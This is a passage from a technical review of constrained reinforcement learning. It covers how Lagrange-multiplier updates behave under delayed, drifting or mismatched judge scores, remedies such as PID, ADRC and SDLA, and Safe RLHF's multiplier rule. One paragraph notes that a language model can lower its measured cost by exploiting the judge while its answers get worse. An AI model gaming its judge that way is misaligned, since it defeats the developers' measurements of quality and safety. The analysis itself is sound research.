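This table is also an illustration, not a measurement. With a = c = 1, a multiplier step of 0.5 is stable at a delay of one update but far too large to be stable at a delay of ten. For long delays, the limits approach those of the continuous-time model in *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024), which are 0.157 for stability and 0.037 for overshoot at d = 10. The paper also notes that a short delay can speed up convergence. In the recurrence above, with αc²/a = 0.03 and d = 10, each update eventually closes 5% of the gap, compared with 3% without delay, because it responds to an older and larger gap.

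Delay also limits how closely the loop can follow a drifting judge, because the standing violation is v divided by αc²/a, and delay limits how large αc²/a can be. With a delay of ten updates, the violation cannot fall below 6.7v. This is very small when drift is slow, so delay is mainly a problem when the judge or the policy changes quickly.

A policy that does not settle between dual updates tolerates less delay. For small steps, the earlier stability condition αc² < a becomes

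(1 + d)αc² < a

With η = 0.001, α = 0.1 and no delay, each swing is 75% as large as the one before. A delay of ten updates makes the left side 1.1, and each swing is about 3% larger than the last. A moving average of past scores has nearly the same effect as a fixed delay equal to the average age of the scores in it, so smoothing a noisy judge's scores also reduces the damping.

Experiments on image classifiers support the inverse relation between delay and step size. Giladi and colleagues trained a network to a steady state, introduced a delay and searched for the largest learning rate at which the network stayed there. The inverse of that rate grew linearly with the delay. In another test, a network trained with a delay of 32 updates and an unadjusted learning rate had 10% accuracy on a ten-class task, which is chance. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to the delay raised accuracy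 to 88.6%, compared with 90.4% for large-batch training without delay. They calculated that the same relation holds for random delays, which are more realistic for a busy judge.

Giladi and colleagues also found that ordinary momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, lowers the largest stable learning rate under delay. Some constrained methods update the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that includes momentum, so the multiplier may need a smaller step than the formula gives when the judge is late. However, they tested delayed updates to an image classifier's weights, with no multiplier.

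### Periodic changes in level and sensitivity

A judge's scores can also move back and forth, for instance when a developer alternates between two judges or two rubrics. Baelde models this by varying either the constraint's level b or its sensitivity c as a sine wave in the quadratic model. The level b is the shortfall of a fixed policy at θ = 0, and it falls when a judge becomes more lenient. The sensitivity c is how much a change in the policy changes the score, and it falls when a judge starts to give nearly every answer the same rating, as one newer model version did in Zhang and Yang's audit.

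Let the level b_t vary by ±A around b. The best multiplier at any moment is ab_t/c², so it varies over a range of 2Aa/c². When the level changes slowly, the actual multiplier covers the same range whatever the step sizes. With A = 0.1 the range is 0.2. This swing is the correct response to the changing level, and a developer cannot remove it by tuning without letting the policy violate the constraint. A slow multiplier swings less when the judge's cycle is short. In one of Baelde's examples, the range falls from 0.2 to 0.02 for a cycle of 63 updates, but the policy then violates the constraint during part of each cycle.

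Fast multipliers amplify changes in level whose frequency is close to that of the loop's own swings. At the worst frequency, the range in Baelde's calculations is 0.29 for r = 1, 2.1 for r = 10 and 22.3 for r = 100. The last two would take λ below zero, which the dual update forbids, so they indicate the strength of the effect and not the size of a real swing. In the linear model, changes in level add a bounded swing to a stable loop but cannot make it unstable.

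Changes in sensitivity can make the loop unstable, but only if the two updates receive different signals. Baelde writes the sensitivity in the policy step as c_θ = c(1 + ε_θ sin ωt) and the one in the dual update as c_λ = c(1 + ε_λ sin ωt). The size of the signal mismatch is |ε_λ − ε_θ|. To see its effect, measure θ and λ from the solution and define the energy of a swing as V = αθ² + ηλ². In continuous time,

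dV/dt = −2ηαaθ² + 2ηα(c_λ − c_θ)θλ

The first term always removes energy. The second is zero when both updates use the same sensitivity, even if that sensitivity varies, and the swings then die out. If the sensitivities differ, the second term can add energy. During a swing, θ and λ are a quarter of a cycle apart, so their product θλ alternates in sign at twice the frequency of the swing. A mismatch that alternates at this doubled frequency, with the right timing, can therefore add energy in every cycle, an effect called parametric resonance.

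Whether the swings grow depends on the reduced damping, ζ = σ/ω₀. Here σ is the rate at which undisturbed swings die out per update, about η(a − αc²)/2, and ω₀ = c√(ηα) is their frequency. At the most dangerous frequency, the mismatch adds |ε_λ − ε_θ|ω₀/4 to the growth rate, so the loop becomes unstable when

|ε_λ − ε_θ| > 4ζ

With η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, σ is 0.00045 and ω₀ is 0.01, so ζ is 0.045 and the threshold is 0.18. A mismatch of 0.15 adds 0.000375 to the growth rate, which is less than the damping of 0.00045, so the swings shrink. A mismatch of 0.20 adds 0.0005, which is more than the damping, so they grow. Baelde computed the exact growth rates for the step-by-step updates, which give the following swings, each lasting about 629 updates.

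| ε_θ | ε_λ | Mismatch | Size of a swing relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 103% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 120% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 301% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 87% |

In the last row, the swings still shrink when the sensitivity varies by 90% in both updates, but they triple each time when it varies by that much in the dual update alone.

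The mismatch is dangerous only in a narrow range of frequencies around one cycle per 314 updates. At a mismatch of 0.3, Baelde found no effect on the growth rate at 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 or 2.5 times that frequency. An irregular mismatch, spread over many frequencies, is less dangerous than a regular one. When its band of frequencies was 32 times as wide as σ, the loop tolerated 3.3 times as much mismatch.

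The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the step-size ratio r, falling from 0.57 at r = 10 to 0.18 at r = 100 and 0.057 at r = 1,000. For OmniSafe's default settings, where r is 117, the formula gives 0.18 if a = c = 1. When r is at or below a²/(4c²), the loop does not oscillate on its own, so the resonance cannot occur. Baelde also tested these predictions on a small simulated agent, and the results broadly agreed except in a variant that used PID control.

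### One estimate for both updates

Baelde's main remedy is to use the same estimate of the constraint in both updates, which makes the mismatch zero at every frequency. This is not how the three public codebases discussed earlier work. Their policy step uses a learned cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, while their dual update uses the average cost measured in the batch. The critic learns from past data, so it lags when the environment changes. If the true sensitivity varies by a fraction ε and the critic follows it with a time constant of τ updates, the mismatch is

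ε ωτ / √(1 + ω²τ²)

In the example with the threshold of 0.18, if the sensitivity varies by 50% at the most destabilizing frequency, the loop becomes unstable once the critic's time constant exceeds about 19 updates.

Developers can align the signals by passing the critic's estimate to the dual update, or by computing the policy gradient through the estimator that the dual update already uses. Compensating for a known change in sensitivity requires changing both step sizes together. Adjusting only the multiplier's step steadies the dual update but leaves the policy step as it was, which can create the mismatch the adjustment was meant to prevent. Where the two signals must differ, a smaller r raises the tolerance but slows the correction of violations.

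The drawback of a shared estimate is its bias. The dual update drives the estimated violation to zero, so a critic that understates the violation by δ leaves a true violation of δ. Baelde considers this acceptable because a developer can compare the critic with the raw measurement and shift the target by the difference. In the advertising application, the raw measurement is money spent, which is exact. For a language model, it is usually the judge's own score. If the critic overstates the judge's rating by 0.1 and the judge overrates quality by 0.5, the policy ends 0.6 points below the floor, and the comparison reveals only 0.1 of that shortfall. Measuring the rest requires scores from outside the loop, such as audited samples.

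### Signals in language-model training

Language-model methods also commonly use different signals for the policy and dual updates. Dai and colleagues train the policy on cost advantages, which compare an answer's cost with the cost predicted by a value model. They also add half of the KL penalty to the answer's cost. Their dual update uses a moving average of the cost model's current and earlier outputs, without the penalty.

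The resulting mismatch is probably smaller than in an algorithm that computes its policy gradient through a critic. In Safe RLHF, each answer's fresh cost score still enters the advantage, and the value model is largely a subtracted baseline. A baseline that lags behind a changed judge mostly adds noise and barely changes the average direction of the policy step. The moving average is more likely to cause trouble because it delays the dual update.

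Group normalisation produces a larger difference. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with multipliers that respond to the batch-average rate of violations, and shows that the order of operations matters. If the developer adds reward and weighted cost before normalising, the divisor depends on λ. When reward and cost are uncorrelated and have equal standard deviations, the cost's weight after normalisation is λ/√(1 + λ²), so raising λ from 1 to 10 raises the weight only from 0.71 to 0.995.

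Their experiments with a driving model show this loss of control. Under the combined normalisation, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance remained below the target and the model kept improving its progress along the route. When they normalised each component separately and applied the multipliers afterwards, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. In a simpler grid world, the combined normalisation had the opposite effect, pushing violations well below their limit while the multipliers were small. Both tasks used fixed rules as constraints, so the distortion came from the normalisation, not a judge.

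Separate normalisation has a side effect when the judge changes. Suppose a new judge version halves every difference between answers' ratings. The normalised scores stay the same because the standard deviation also halves, but the batch average now moves only half as much when the policy changes. The sensitivity changes in the dual update but not in the policy step, so the whole change becomes a mismatch between the two. This follows from the formulas, and Girgis and colleagues did not test it.

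*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) presents a method for simulated agents that adds a second term, η₂(s − τ), to the usual cost violation in the dual update. Here s is the average score that a vision-language model gives for a negative prompt, which describes what the agent should avoid, and τ is the reference level for that score. The dual update uses the raw scores, whereas the reward uses them after confidence filtering and reweighting. The multiplier stops moving when the two terms cancel, so a biased judge would shift the agent's actual cost away from its budget. If s stays 0.2 above τ, the cost settles 0.2η₂ below the budget. If the model underrates danger and s stays 0.2 below τ, the cost settles 0.2η₂ above the budget.

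### Judges that change in jumps

When a provider replaces a judge, the scores make a single, permanent jump, whereas Baelde's resonance needs a mismatch that keeps alternating. *Online Optimization as a Feedback Controller* (2018) has a more relevant result for a single jump. When a disturbance stays constant, a loop that meets the paper's stability condition converges exponentially to the solution for that disturbance. Applied here, this means the loop recovers from each jump if the next one does not come too soon, but it settles at the new judge's standard, whether or not that standard is better.

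The multiplier can swing widely before it settles after a sudden change in the judge. If the judge becomes stricter by 0.1 points in the loop with η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the multiplier λ has to move only from 1.0 to 1.1. But it first climbs to about 2.0, roughly 160 updates after the jump, then falls to about 0.3 and approaches 1.1 over several more swings. A jump of more than about 0.14 points would take λ to zero on the way down. The linear formulas no longer apply from then on, because λ cannot become negative.

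A lasting jump in the judge's sensitivity can destabilise the loop even without mismatch. With α = 0.5 and a = c = 1, αc² is 0.5 and the loop is stable. If a new judge responds 50% more strongly to every change in the policy, αc² rises to 1.125, which exceeds a, so the swings grow. Baelde's result on shared signals does not rule out this instability, because for step-by-step updates it requires a margin on the step sizes that α = 0.5 does not satisfy.

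Periodic forcing describes a developer who switches between two judges on a fixed schedule. Suppose one judge's sensitivity is 15% above their average and the other's is 15% below, the policy step uses normalised scores, and the developer switches every 157 updates. The sensitivity then follows a square wave with a period of 314 updates, and the sine wave at that period has an amplitude of 0.15 × 4/π, or 0.19. This is just above the threshold of 0.18, so under the linear model the swings would grow.

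The swings would grow slowly, though. At a mismatch of 0.20, a swing takes about 14,000 updates to double, far more than the 80 steps of Han's runs. The model also has only one policy parameter. Baelde states that reducing a real network to one curvature a and one sensitivity c introduces an error of unknown size, and that the analysis doesn't cover several constraints that change at different frequencies.

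## Experiments in simulated control tasks

In a simulated control task, software moves a virtual robot and counts every contact with a hazard, so the cost has no measurement bias. If the multiplier oscillates, a faulty judge cannot be the cause. These experiments therefore test remedies for instability in the training loop itself: extra terms in the multiplier's update, limits on the multiplier, and a shared cost estimate. A violation usually means that the average cost exceeds a set limit.

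### PID control

The plain dual update sets the multiplier from a running sum of violations, which engineers call integral control. Its drawback is the quarter-cycle lag between violation and multiplier. Stooke and colleagues add two terms that react sooner. With J as the mean cost per episode and d as the limit, each update computes

Δ = J − d

D = max(0, J − J_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

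Here Δ is the current violation, I is the running sum, D is the latest increase in cost, and J_prev is the previous cost. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain update.

When the constraint is a floor, Δ is the shortfall below it. The table shows the rule applied to the five ratings from the concise-answer example, with K_I = 0.5, K_P = 0.5 and K_D = 0. The ratings are fixed here, although in a real run a different λ would change them.

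| Update | Shortfall | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The proportional term raises λ more at the first shortfall and lowers it faster once the rating passes 7. In the quadratic model, it increases the curvature from a to a + K_P c². With a = c = 1, η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, a gain of K_P = 1 reduces each swing to 55% of the one before, compared with 75% for the plain update. At K_P = 19 the swings disappear. Unlike regularisation, the proportional term leaves the resting point unchanged, because it is zero when the violation is zero.

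The disadvantage of the proportional term is that it passes noise in the judge's scores directly to λ. With K_P = 19, an error of 0.1 in the judge's batch average moves λ by 1.9 at once, whereas the integral term would move it by 0.01. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional term with a moving average whose factor is 0.95. If 0.95 is the weight on the old average, the smoothing delays the scores by 19 updates on average. This delay is short compared with the 628-update swings of the quadratic example, but it would weaken the damping in a loop that oscillates faster.

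The derivative term acts before the cost reaches the limit. It responds only to increases in cost, so it never slows a fall. In the concise-answer table it would be zero from the second update on, because the rating rises throughout. Since the term also counts random increases, noise alone pushes λ up on average. The running sum can offset that push as long as it stays above zero.

When the judge drifts steadily, adding a proportional term to the multiplier update does not change the steady-state constraint violation if the integral gain stays the same. But the term adds damping, which allows a larger integral gain, and the larger gain reduces the violation.

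### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a robot earns reward by reaching goals and incurs cost by touching hazards. They used three robots, from a simple point to a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and combined the multiplier with PPO. Training started from random policies. One run in the hardest task covered 40 million simulator steps, or about 3,000 multiplier updates at their batch size.

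The plain multiplier overshot or oscillated in most environments. In four tasks, the researchers varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and compared K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1, averaging four runs per setting. They measured safety by total violations during training. The proportional term lowered this total in every task for K_I below 0.1. In the task where they plotted return against violations, it also gave combinations of high return and low violation that the plain multiplier did not reach at any K_I. The paper plots these results but does not give percentage reductions.

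Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the return. With K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes and the policy learned less. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high.

A larger K_I reduced the oscillations, which seems to contradict the quadratic model, where a faster multiplier makes oscillations take longer to die out. Baelde suggests that the disturbances may come from the policy's own learning, at a frequency that does not depend on K_I. Raising K_I would then move the loop's natural frequency above that of the disturbances and shrink the oscillations. If so, the oscillations should be largest at a middle value of K_I, but Baelde has not tested this.

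In two further runs, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in one task and from 50 to 100 in another. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less. Raising the limit resembles switching to a more lenient judge, so after such a switch the same term would delay the loss of quality and give a developer more time to notice it.

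They also multiplied or divided all rewards by 10. Without a correction, this had the same effect on the loop as dividing or multiplying every gain by 10, respectively. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, training was nearly identical across all the reward scales. A developer could use the same correction when a new judge scores on a wider or narrower range. However, the correction rescales only the policy step, so it creates the same signal mismatch as separate normalisation.

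### Wind-up, clipping and multiplier floors

Wind-up is a problem that occurs when a running sum keeps changing after the multiplier has reached a limit. Suppose the sum can go negative and the rating stays 0.8 above the floor for 100 updates. The sum falls to about −80. If the rating then drops to 0.4 below the floor, the sum takes 200 updates to return to zero, and the integral term adds no penalty until then. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by clipping the sum, as well as λ, at zero.

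Wind-up can also occur at an upper limit. If a developer caps λ at 10 but not the running sum used to compute it, the sum keeps growing during a long violation and holds λ at 10 long after the violation ends. A judge that overstates harm could cause this. In Han's runs with inflated scores, λ reached its cap. If the sum had been uncapped in those runs, switching to a more accurate judge would not have lowered λ immediately.

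Stooke and colleagues set no upper limit on the multiplier λ, but they divide the policy's whole objective by 1 + λ to keep its steps from growing too large. The cost then has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which rises only from 0.91 to 0.99 as λ goes from 10 to 100. The policy barely reacts to this increase, but λ has to fall back to around 10 before the weight drops noticeably.

Clipping also changes how an instability develops. Baelde simulated a sensitivity mismatch of 0.3 in the quadratic model for 62,800 updates. λ grew to more than 4 million without clipping, but never exceeded 3.9 when clipped at zero, though it kept oscillating and spent 28% of the updates at zero. A loop may therefore be unstable even if its multiplier stays within a moderate range.

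In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) train a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain whose battery must end each trip within 0.2 percentage points of a 55% charge. In their earlier method, the multiplier shrank by a fixed fraction whenever a batch had no violations, so it approached zero during long stretches without violations and the constraint stopped influencing the policy.

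The new rule keeps λ between a positive minimum and a maximum. If a batch contains any violation, the rule multiplies λ by a fixed factor above 1. Otherwise, it shrinks λ by a fraction δ. With invented values of δ = 0.05, a minimum of 0.1 and a starting λ of 1, λ reaches the minimum after 45 updates without a violation and stays there until the next one occurs.

The minimum matters because the policy in use differs from the policy in training. During training, the controller adds random variation to its actions, and the violations come from those varied actions. In use, it takes the average action every time. Rownak and colleagues show that the finished controller's violation can exceed the training average by up to

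½ C Σ_t tr(Σ_t)

where C bounds the curvature of the final charge as a function of the actions, and tr(Σ_t) is the total variance of the actions at step t. A controller can therefore pass every training batch and still miss the charge band in use. Language models have a similar gap when developers train on randomly sampled answers but deploy the model with less randomness.

Rownak and colleagues prove that the best policy under the penalty satisfies the constraint exactly if the multiplier's minimum exceeds the value the constrained problem needs, but they do not claim that training reaches that policy. In one representative run, all 32 tested settings of the controller ended within the band on six driving cycles. Over ten runs, the method kept more settings within the band than a version with a learned critic did. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the minimum, because both versions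 handled the final charge in the same way.

A positive minimum on λ has a different effect when the constraint is an average floor on helpfulness. In the powertrain task, the penalty applies only outside the charge band, so it does not influence trips that end inside it. In the concise-answer case, λ multiplies the rating itself, so with a minimum of 0.1, an extra rating point would always be worth at least 10 tokens, even with the average far above 7. Answers would be somewhat longer than necessary, but training would continue to reward helpfulness to some extent when a lenient judge drives λ down. That reward would still depend on the judge's ranking of answers, including any errors in it.

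### Disturbance rejection and structural adaptation

Two papers from 2026 propose methods meant to react faster than PID control or need less tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything other than the multiplier that affects the cost as one unknown disturbance. An observer, a small calculation that runs alongside training, estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier then cancels it.

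In the second part of the method, the multiplier steers the cost towards a reference r that starts at the current cost and smoothly approaches the limit. If the cost is steady at the start, the gap between r and the limit after time t is (1 + kt)e^(−kt) times its initial size, where k sets the speed. The gap halves by kt = 1.7 and falls to a tenth by kt = 3.9. This avoids an abrupt rise in λ but, by design, permits violations early in training.

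Combining the two parts gives

λ = (p + ωq)(J − r) + ωp ∫(J − r) dt + (q + ω)(J′ − r′) − r″

where p and q are control gains, ω is the observer's gain, and primes are rates of change. If r stays at the limit, this is PID control, which Zhang and colleagues prove is a special case. In the final rule, the observer appears only through ω, which increases all three PID gains at once. The new elements are therefore the moving target and a method for choosing the gains. That method requires bounds on how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost and how quickly it changes, which a developer would have to estimate.

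Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough ω, their disturbance estimate has a smaller error than the one implied by integral control, and a smaller lag at frequencies that depend on the gains. The theorem does not compare ADRC with PID control. On tasks from OmniSafe, the largest reductions they report are 74% in violations, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. If the judge drifted, the observer would treat the drift as another disturbance and cancel it, so the policy would follow the judge's current standard.

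Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the running sum altogether. Their method, SDLA, computes λ afresh from each batch by minimising

τ log[(1/M) Σ e^((R_i − λC_i)/τ)] + λ(d − C̄) + λ²/(2β)

over values of λ between 0 and a cap. R_i and C_i are the reward and cost of episode i, M is the number of episodes, C̄ is their mean cost, and τ and β are settings. Away from the two ends of the range, the solution satisfies

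λ = β(C̄ + m − d)

where m is another average of the costs, with more weight on episodes that have a high reward after the penalty. If every episode costs the same amount C, this becomes λ = β(2C − d). With their settings of β = 0.1 and d = 25, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit. The multiplier thus acts before a violation and, with no memory of past violations, cannot wind up.

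Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with a plain multiplier on two simulated walking robots, with five runs per method.

| Task | Method | Updates in violation | Mean change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Plain multiplier | 38.7% | 0.0075 |
| Ant | SDLA | 6.7% | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d | Plain multiplier | 41.7% | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d | SDLA | 13.0% | 0.1154 |

SDLA's multiplier changed at least ten times as much per update, yet the policy violated the limit far less often. A smooth multiplier curve is therefore poor evidence that a constraint holds.

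Some of SDLA's improvement comes from keeping the cost further below the limit of 25. On Ant, the final cost averaged 19.73 with SDLA and 22.46 with the plain multiplier, and a cost that fluctuates around a lower value crosses the limit less often. Yu and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that starts to penalise at the same cost as SDLA and responds equally strongly when episodes have equal costs. It violated the limit in 24.8% of updates, compared with 6.7% for SDLA, so penalising early does not by itself explain SDLA's result. But the simpler rule's final cost averaged 25.47, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of better control from that of a lower average cost.

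The researchers compared SDLA with PID control on HASARD, a benchmark of tasks with first-person camera images. SDLA's mean cost met the budget in all 18 settings, while PID control exceeded it in nine, by at most 5%. SDLA also had a lower cost than PID control in all 18 settings and a higher reward in 17. A lower cost normally limits the reward, so more accurate tracking of the budget cannot explain both results. SDLA may have helped the policy learn better, or the training set-ups may have differed, since the researchers ran SDLA five times themselves but took the PID results from an archive with three runs per method.

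SDLA keeps no running sum, so it does not generally bring the cost exactly to the limit. Yu and colleagues prove, for small tabular problems, that it can reach the exact solution for a particular value of β, but that value depends on the optimal multiplier, which the developer does not know in advance. Because its multiplier responds more weakly to the measured cost, SDLA is also less sensitive to judge bias. In the quadratic model with a = c = 1, β = 0.1 and equal-cost episodes, a judge that understates every cost by 1 raises the true cost at equilibrium by only 0.17, compared with 1 for an integrating multiplier. This calculation applies while λ is between zero and its cap, and no experiment has tested it.

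### An agent whose cost signals disagree

The methods above all had stable costs. Baelde instead varied the cost in a regular cycle to test whether a signal mismatch makes a learning agent oscillate, as the quadratic model predicts. The agent chooses one number θ between 0 and 1, receives a reward of θ − θ²/2, and must keep the average of c_tθ at or below 0.3. The sensitivity c_t varies around 1 as a sine wave whose amplitude is the modulation depth.

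The agent uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Its cost critic learns from the last 5,000 steps, which cover many cycles, so the policy update uses roughly the average sensitivity. The dual update uses the mean cost of the last ten steps, so it follows the cycle closely. The mismatch between the two updates is therefore about as large as the modulation.

Baelde counts a run as locked when the multiplier begins to oscillate strongly at half the frequency of the cost cycle, the sign of parametric resonance. At a depth of 0.4 and a step-size ratio of about 100, 29 of 50 runs with the plain multiplier locked, each with a different random seed or cycle length. With a PID version that had a proportional gain of 1, 2 of 50 runs locked.

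A third version used a shared cost signal. It kept the original dual update but gave the cost critic the current phase of the cycle, so that the policy update also followed the changing sensitivity. None of its 25 runs locked.

| Updates per cost cycle | Locked: plain | Locked: PID | Locked: shared | Return: plain | Return: PID | Return: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.2107 | 0.2168 | 0.2153 |
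| 286 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.2185 | 0.2248 | 0.2294 |
| 242 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.2270 | 0.2321 | 0.2381 |
| 209 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.2382 | 0.2402 | 0.2432 |
| 175 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.2459 | 0.2465 | 0.2447 |

With a constant cost, the plain agent's return was 0.248. At the resonance, a cycle of 242 updates, its return fell by 8%. The shared signal roughly halved this loss, and PID control reduced it by about a quarter. The remaining loss comes from the multiplier's ordinary rise and fall as the cost changes, which occurs even without resonance. This effect is strongest for the slowest cycle, where the shared version never locked but still lost 13%.

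Every group of runs satisfied the average constraint, with some slack. A developer who checked only the average cost would have missed the oscillation and seen only a lower return.

PID control did better than Baelde had predicted. A linear model of the agent predicted that locking would start at a mismatch of 0.15 for the plain version and 0.30 for the PID version. At a depth of 0.4, at least 6 of 10 PID runs should therefore have locked at the resonance, but none did. Baelde attributes this to clipping. The changing cost alone would move the multiplier up and down by 0.77 around a resting value of 0.70, so the multiplier repeatedly hits zero, which interrupts the resonance. In a simulation with clipping, 4 of 10 runs locked.

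The 2 in 50 figure therefore does not measure how much damping the proportional term adds. If the resting multiplier were higher, the swings might not reach zero, and PID control might protect less. Clipping also made the plain version lock at cycle lengths where the linear model predicted stability.

Reducing the step-size ratio made locking less common, as predicted. At a ratio of 10 and a depth of 0.4, the plain agent locked at the resonance in none of 10 runs. At a depth of 0.8, it locked in 9 of 10 runs at one cycle length when the ratio was 10, but in none of 50 runs when the ratio was 1.

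The shared version requires the phase of the cycle, which is often unavailable. For a language-model judge, the equivalent would be a label for the version of the judge that produced each score. A developer who switches between known versions has that label and could give it to a cost critic, but would not have it if a provider updated the judge without announcing it.

### Learned constraints and language models

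In the experiments described so far, the dual update uses costs that the simulator computes. Control researchers also work with learned constraints, which are closer to a judge. A model takes a rule in ordinary language as input, such as an instruction to stay away from water, and predicts whether the robot's behaviour breaks it. An incorrect prediction affects the training loop in the same way as an incorrect score from a judge. The simulator can still record the true violations, so a researcher can separate the predictor's errors from the multiplier's oscillations.

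Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraint from demonstrations. The researcher trains a constraint model to give a high cost to behaviour that the policy shows and the demonstrators avoid. The policy then trains against that cost, and the researcher refits the constraint model to the policy's new behaviour. Each refit can change both the level and the sensitivity of the cost, so judge drift is part of the method. If the researcher refits the model before the loop settles, a plot of λ cannot show whether the swings come from the step sizes or from the changing constraint.

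A simulator scores the constraint at every step with almost no computation, so Stooke and colleagues could collect 40 million scores in one run and repeat each setting four times. In language-model training, a large judge takes much longer to produce a score, which limits the batch size and the number of repeated runs. Smaller batches make the average score noisier, and sensitivity to noise is the main weakness of the proportional and derivative terms.

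The policies are also small. Stooke and colleagues used a network with 512 units per hidden layer, and Baelde's agent chooses a single number. Both learn their task from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained extensively and usually has a KL penalty that adds damping. The gains and step-size ratios that worked for the robots therefore do not carry over directly to language models.

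The largest difference between these tasks and training with a learned judge is that a language model can also lower its measured cost by exploiting the judge, whereas a simulated robot can lower its cost only by touching fewer hazards. PID control, ADRC and SDLA all act on the measured cost, so they could control it better while the model's answers get worse. This failure cannot show up in simulated tasks with exact costs, because the measured cost and the true cost are the same.

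## Language-model experiments with a live multiplier and a frozen judge

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) is an early language-model experiment with a live multiplier and a learned judge. Dai and colleagues described it as, to their knowledge, the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training on human preferences. The multiplier changed throughout training, while the cost model that drove it stayed frozen within each round. Later experiments keep this arrangement or replace the judge with a fixed rule, which makes it easier to separate the judge's errors from instability in the training loop.

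### The three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of their evaluation prompts. In each of three rounds, the latest model answered a set of prompts, and crowdworkers compared and labelled the answers. The researchers trained a new reward model and a new cost model on these labels, then kept both fixed while training the policy against them with PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they also wrote prompts that provoked harmful answers from the latest model and added them to the data.

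The cost model's loss combines harmfulness rankings with safe/unsafe labels. Each label term amounts to a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. The whole loss is therefore a Bradley-Terry loss on a single scale, and a cost of 2 means an estimated 88% chance that the answer is more harmful than the borderline one.

The settings and the cost model's accuracy changed from round to round.

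| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Penalty on squared scores in cost-model training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the cost model | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Answers classified correctly as safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

A ceiling of −3 provides a safety margin, but the size of that margin depends on how widely the cost model spreads its scores. From round 2 on, training added a penalty on squared scores, which pulls them towards zero and makes −3 harder to reach. Each round also used a newly trained cost model, and the loss does not make −3 mean the same thing from one model to the next. The same ceiling may therefore have set different standards in rounds 2 and 3.

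Classification accuracy may have dropped after round 1 because the later data included prompts written to provoke harm, which could have made the answers harder to classify. The drop therefore does not prove that the later cost models were worse. Annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the safety comparisons. Neither percentage in the table measures the error in the average cost, which is used to update λ.

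### A multiplier updated on a logarithmic scale

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k J_C

Here J_C is a moving average of the cost model's outputs minus the ceiling. The logarithm keeps λ positive without clipping. The factor λ_k on the right appears because the update follows the gradient with respect to ln λ, and it makes how fast the multiplier changes depend heavily on its current value.

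If α is 0.04, as in rounds 2 and 3, and the average cost is 1 above the ceiling, one update multiplies λ = 0.1 by e^0.004, raising it to 0.1004, and λ = 5 by e^0.2, raising it to 6.11. The same violation therefore raises a multiplier 50 times as large by about 2,800 times as much.

The next table compares this rule with two others under a constant violation of 1. Li and colleagues' training code uses the middle rule, which omits the factor λ.

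| Quantity added at each update | Updates from λ = 0.1 to 1 | Updates from λ = 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| αJ_C, added to λ | 23 | 100 |
| αJ_C, added to ln λ | 58 | 40 |
| αλJ_C, added to ln λ (Safe RLHF) | 226 | 21 |

For small steps, the Safe RLHF rule lowers 1/λ by αJ_C per update, so 1/λ behaves like a running sum of past slack and can wind up. If the average cost stays 1 below the ceiling for 1,000 updates, λ falls from 1 to 0.024, and it then takes about 1,000 updates with the cost 1 above the ceiling to return to 1. A cost model that understates harm could cause such a fall, and switching to a more accurate one mid-training would then have little effect for hundreds of updates. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem between rounds by restarting λ at 0.5 or 1 each time.

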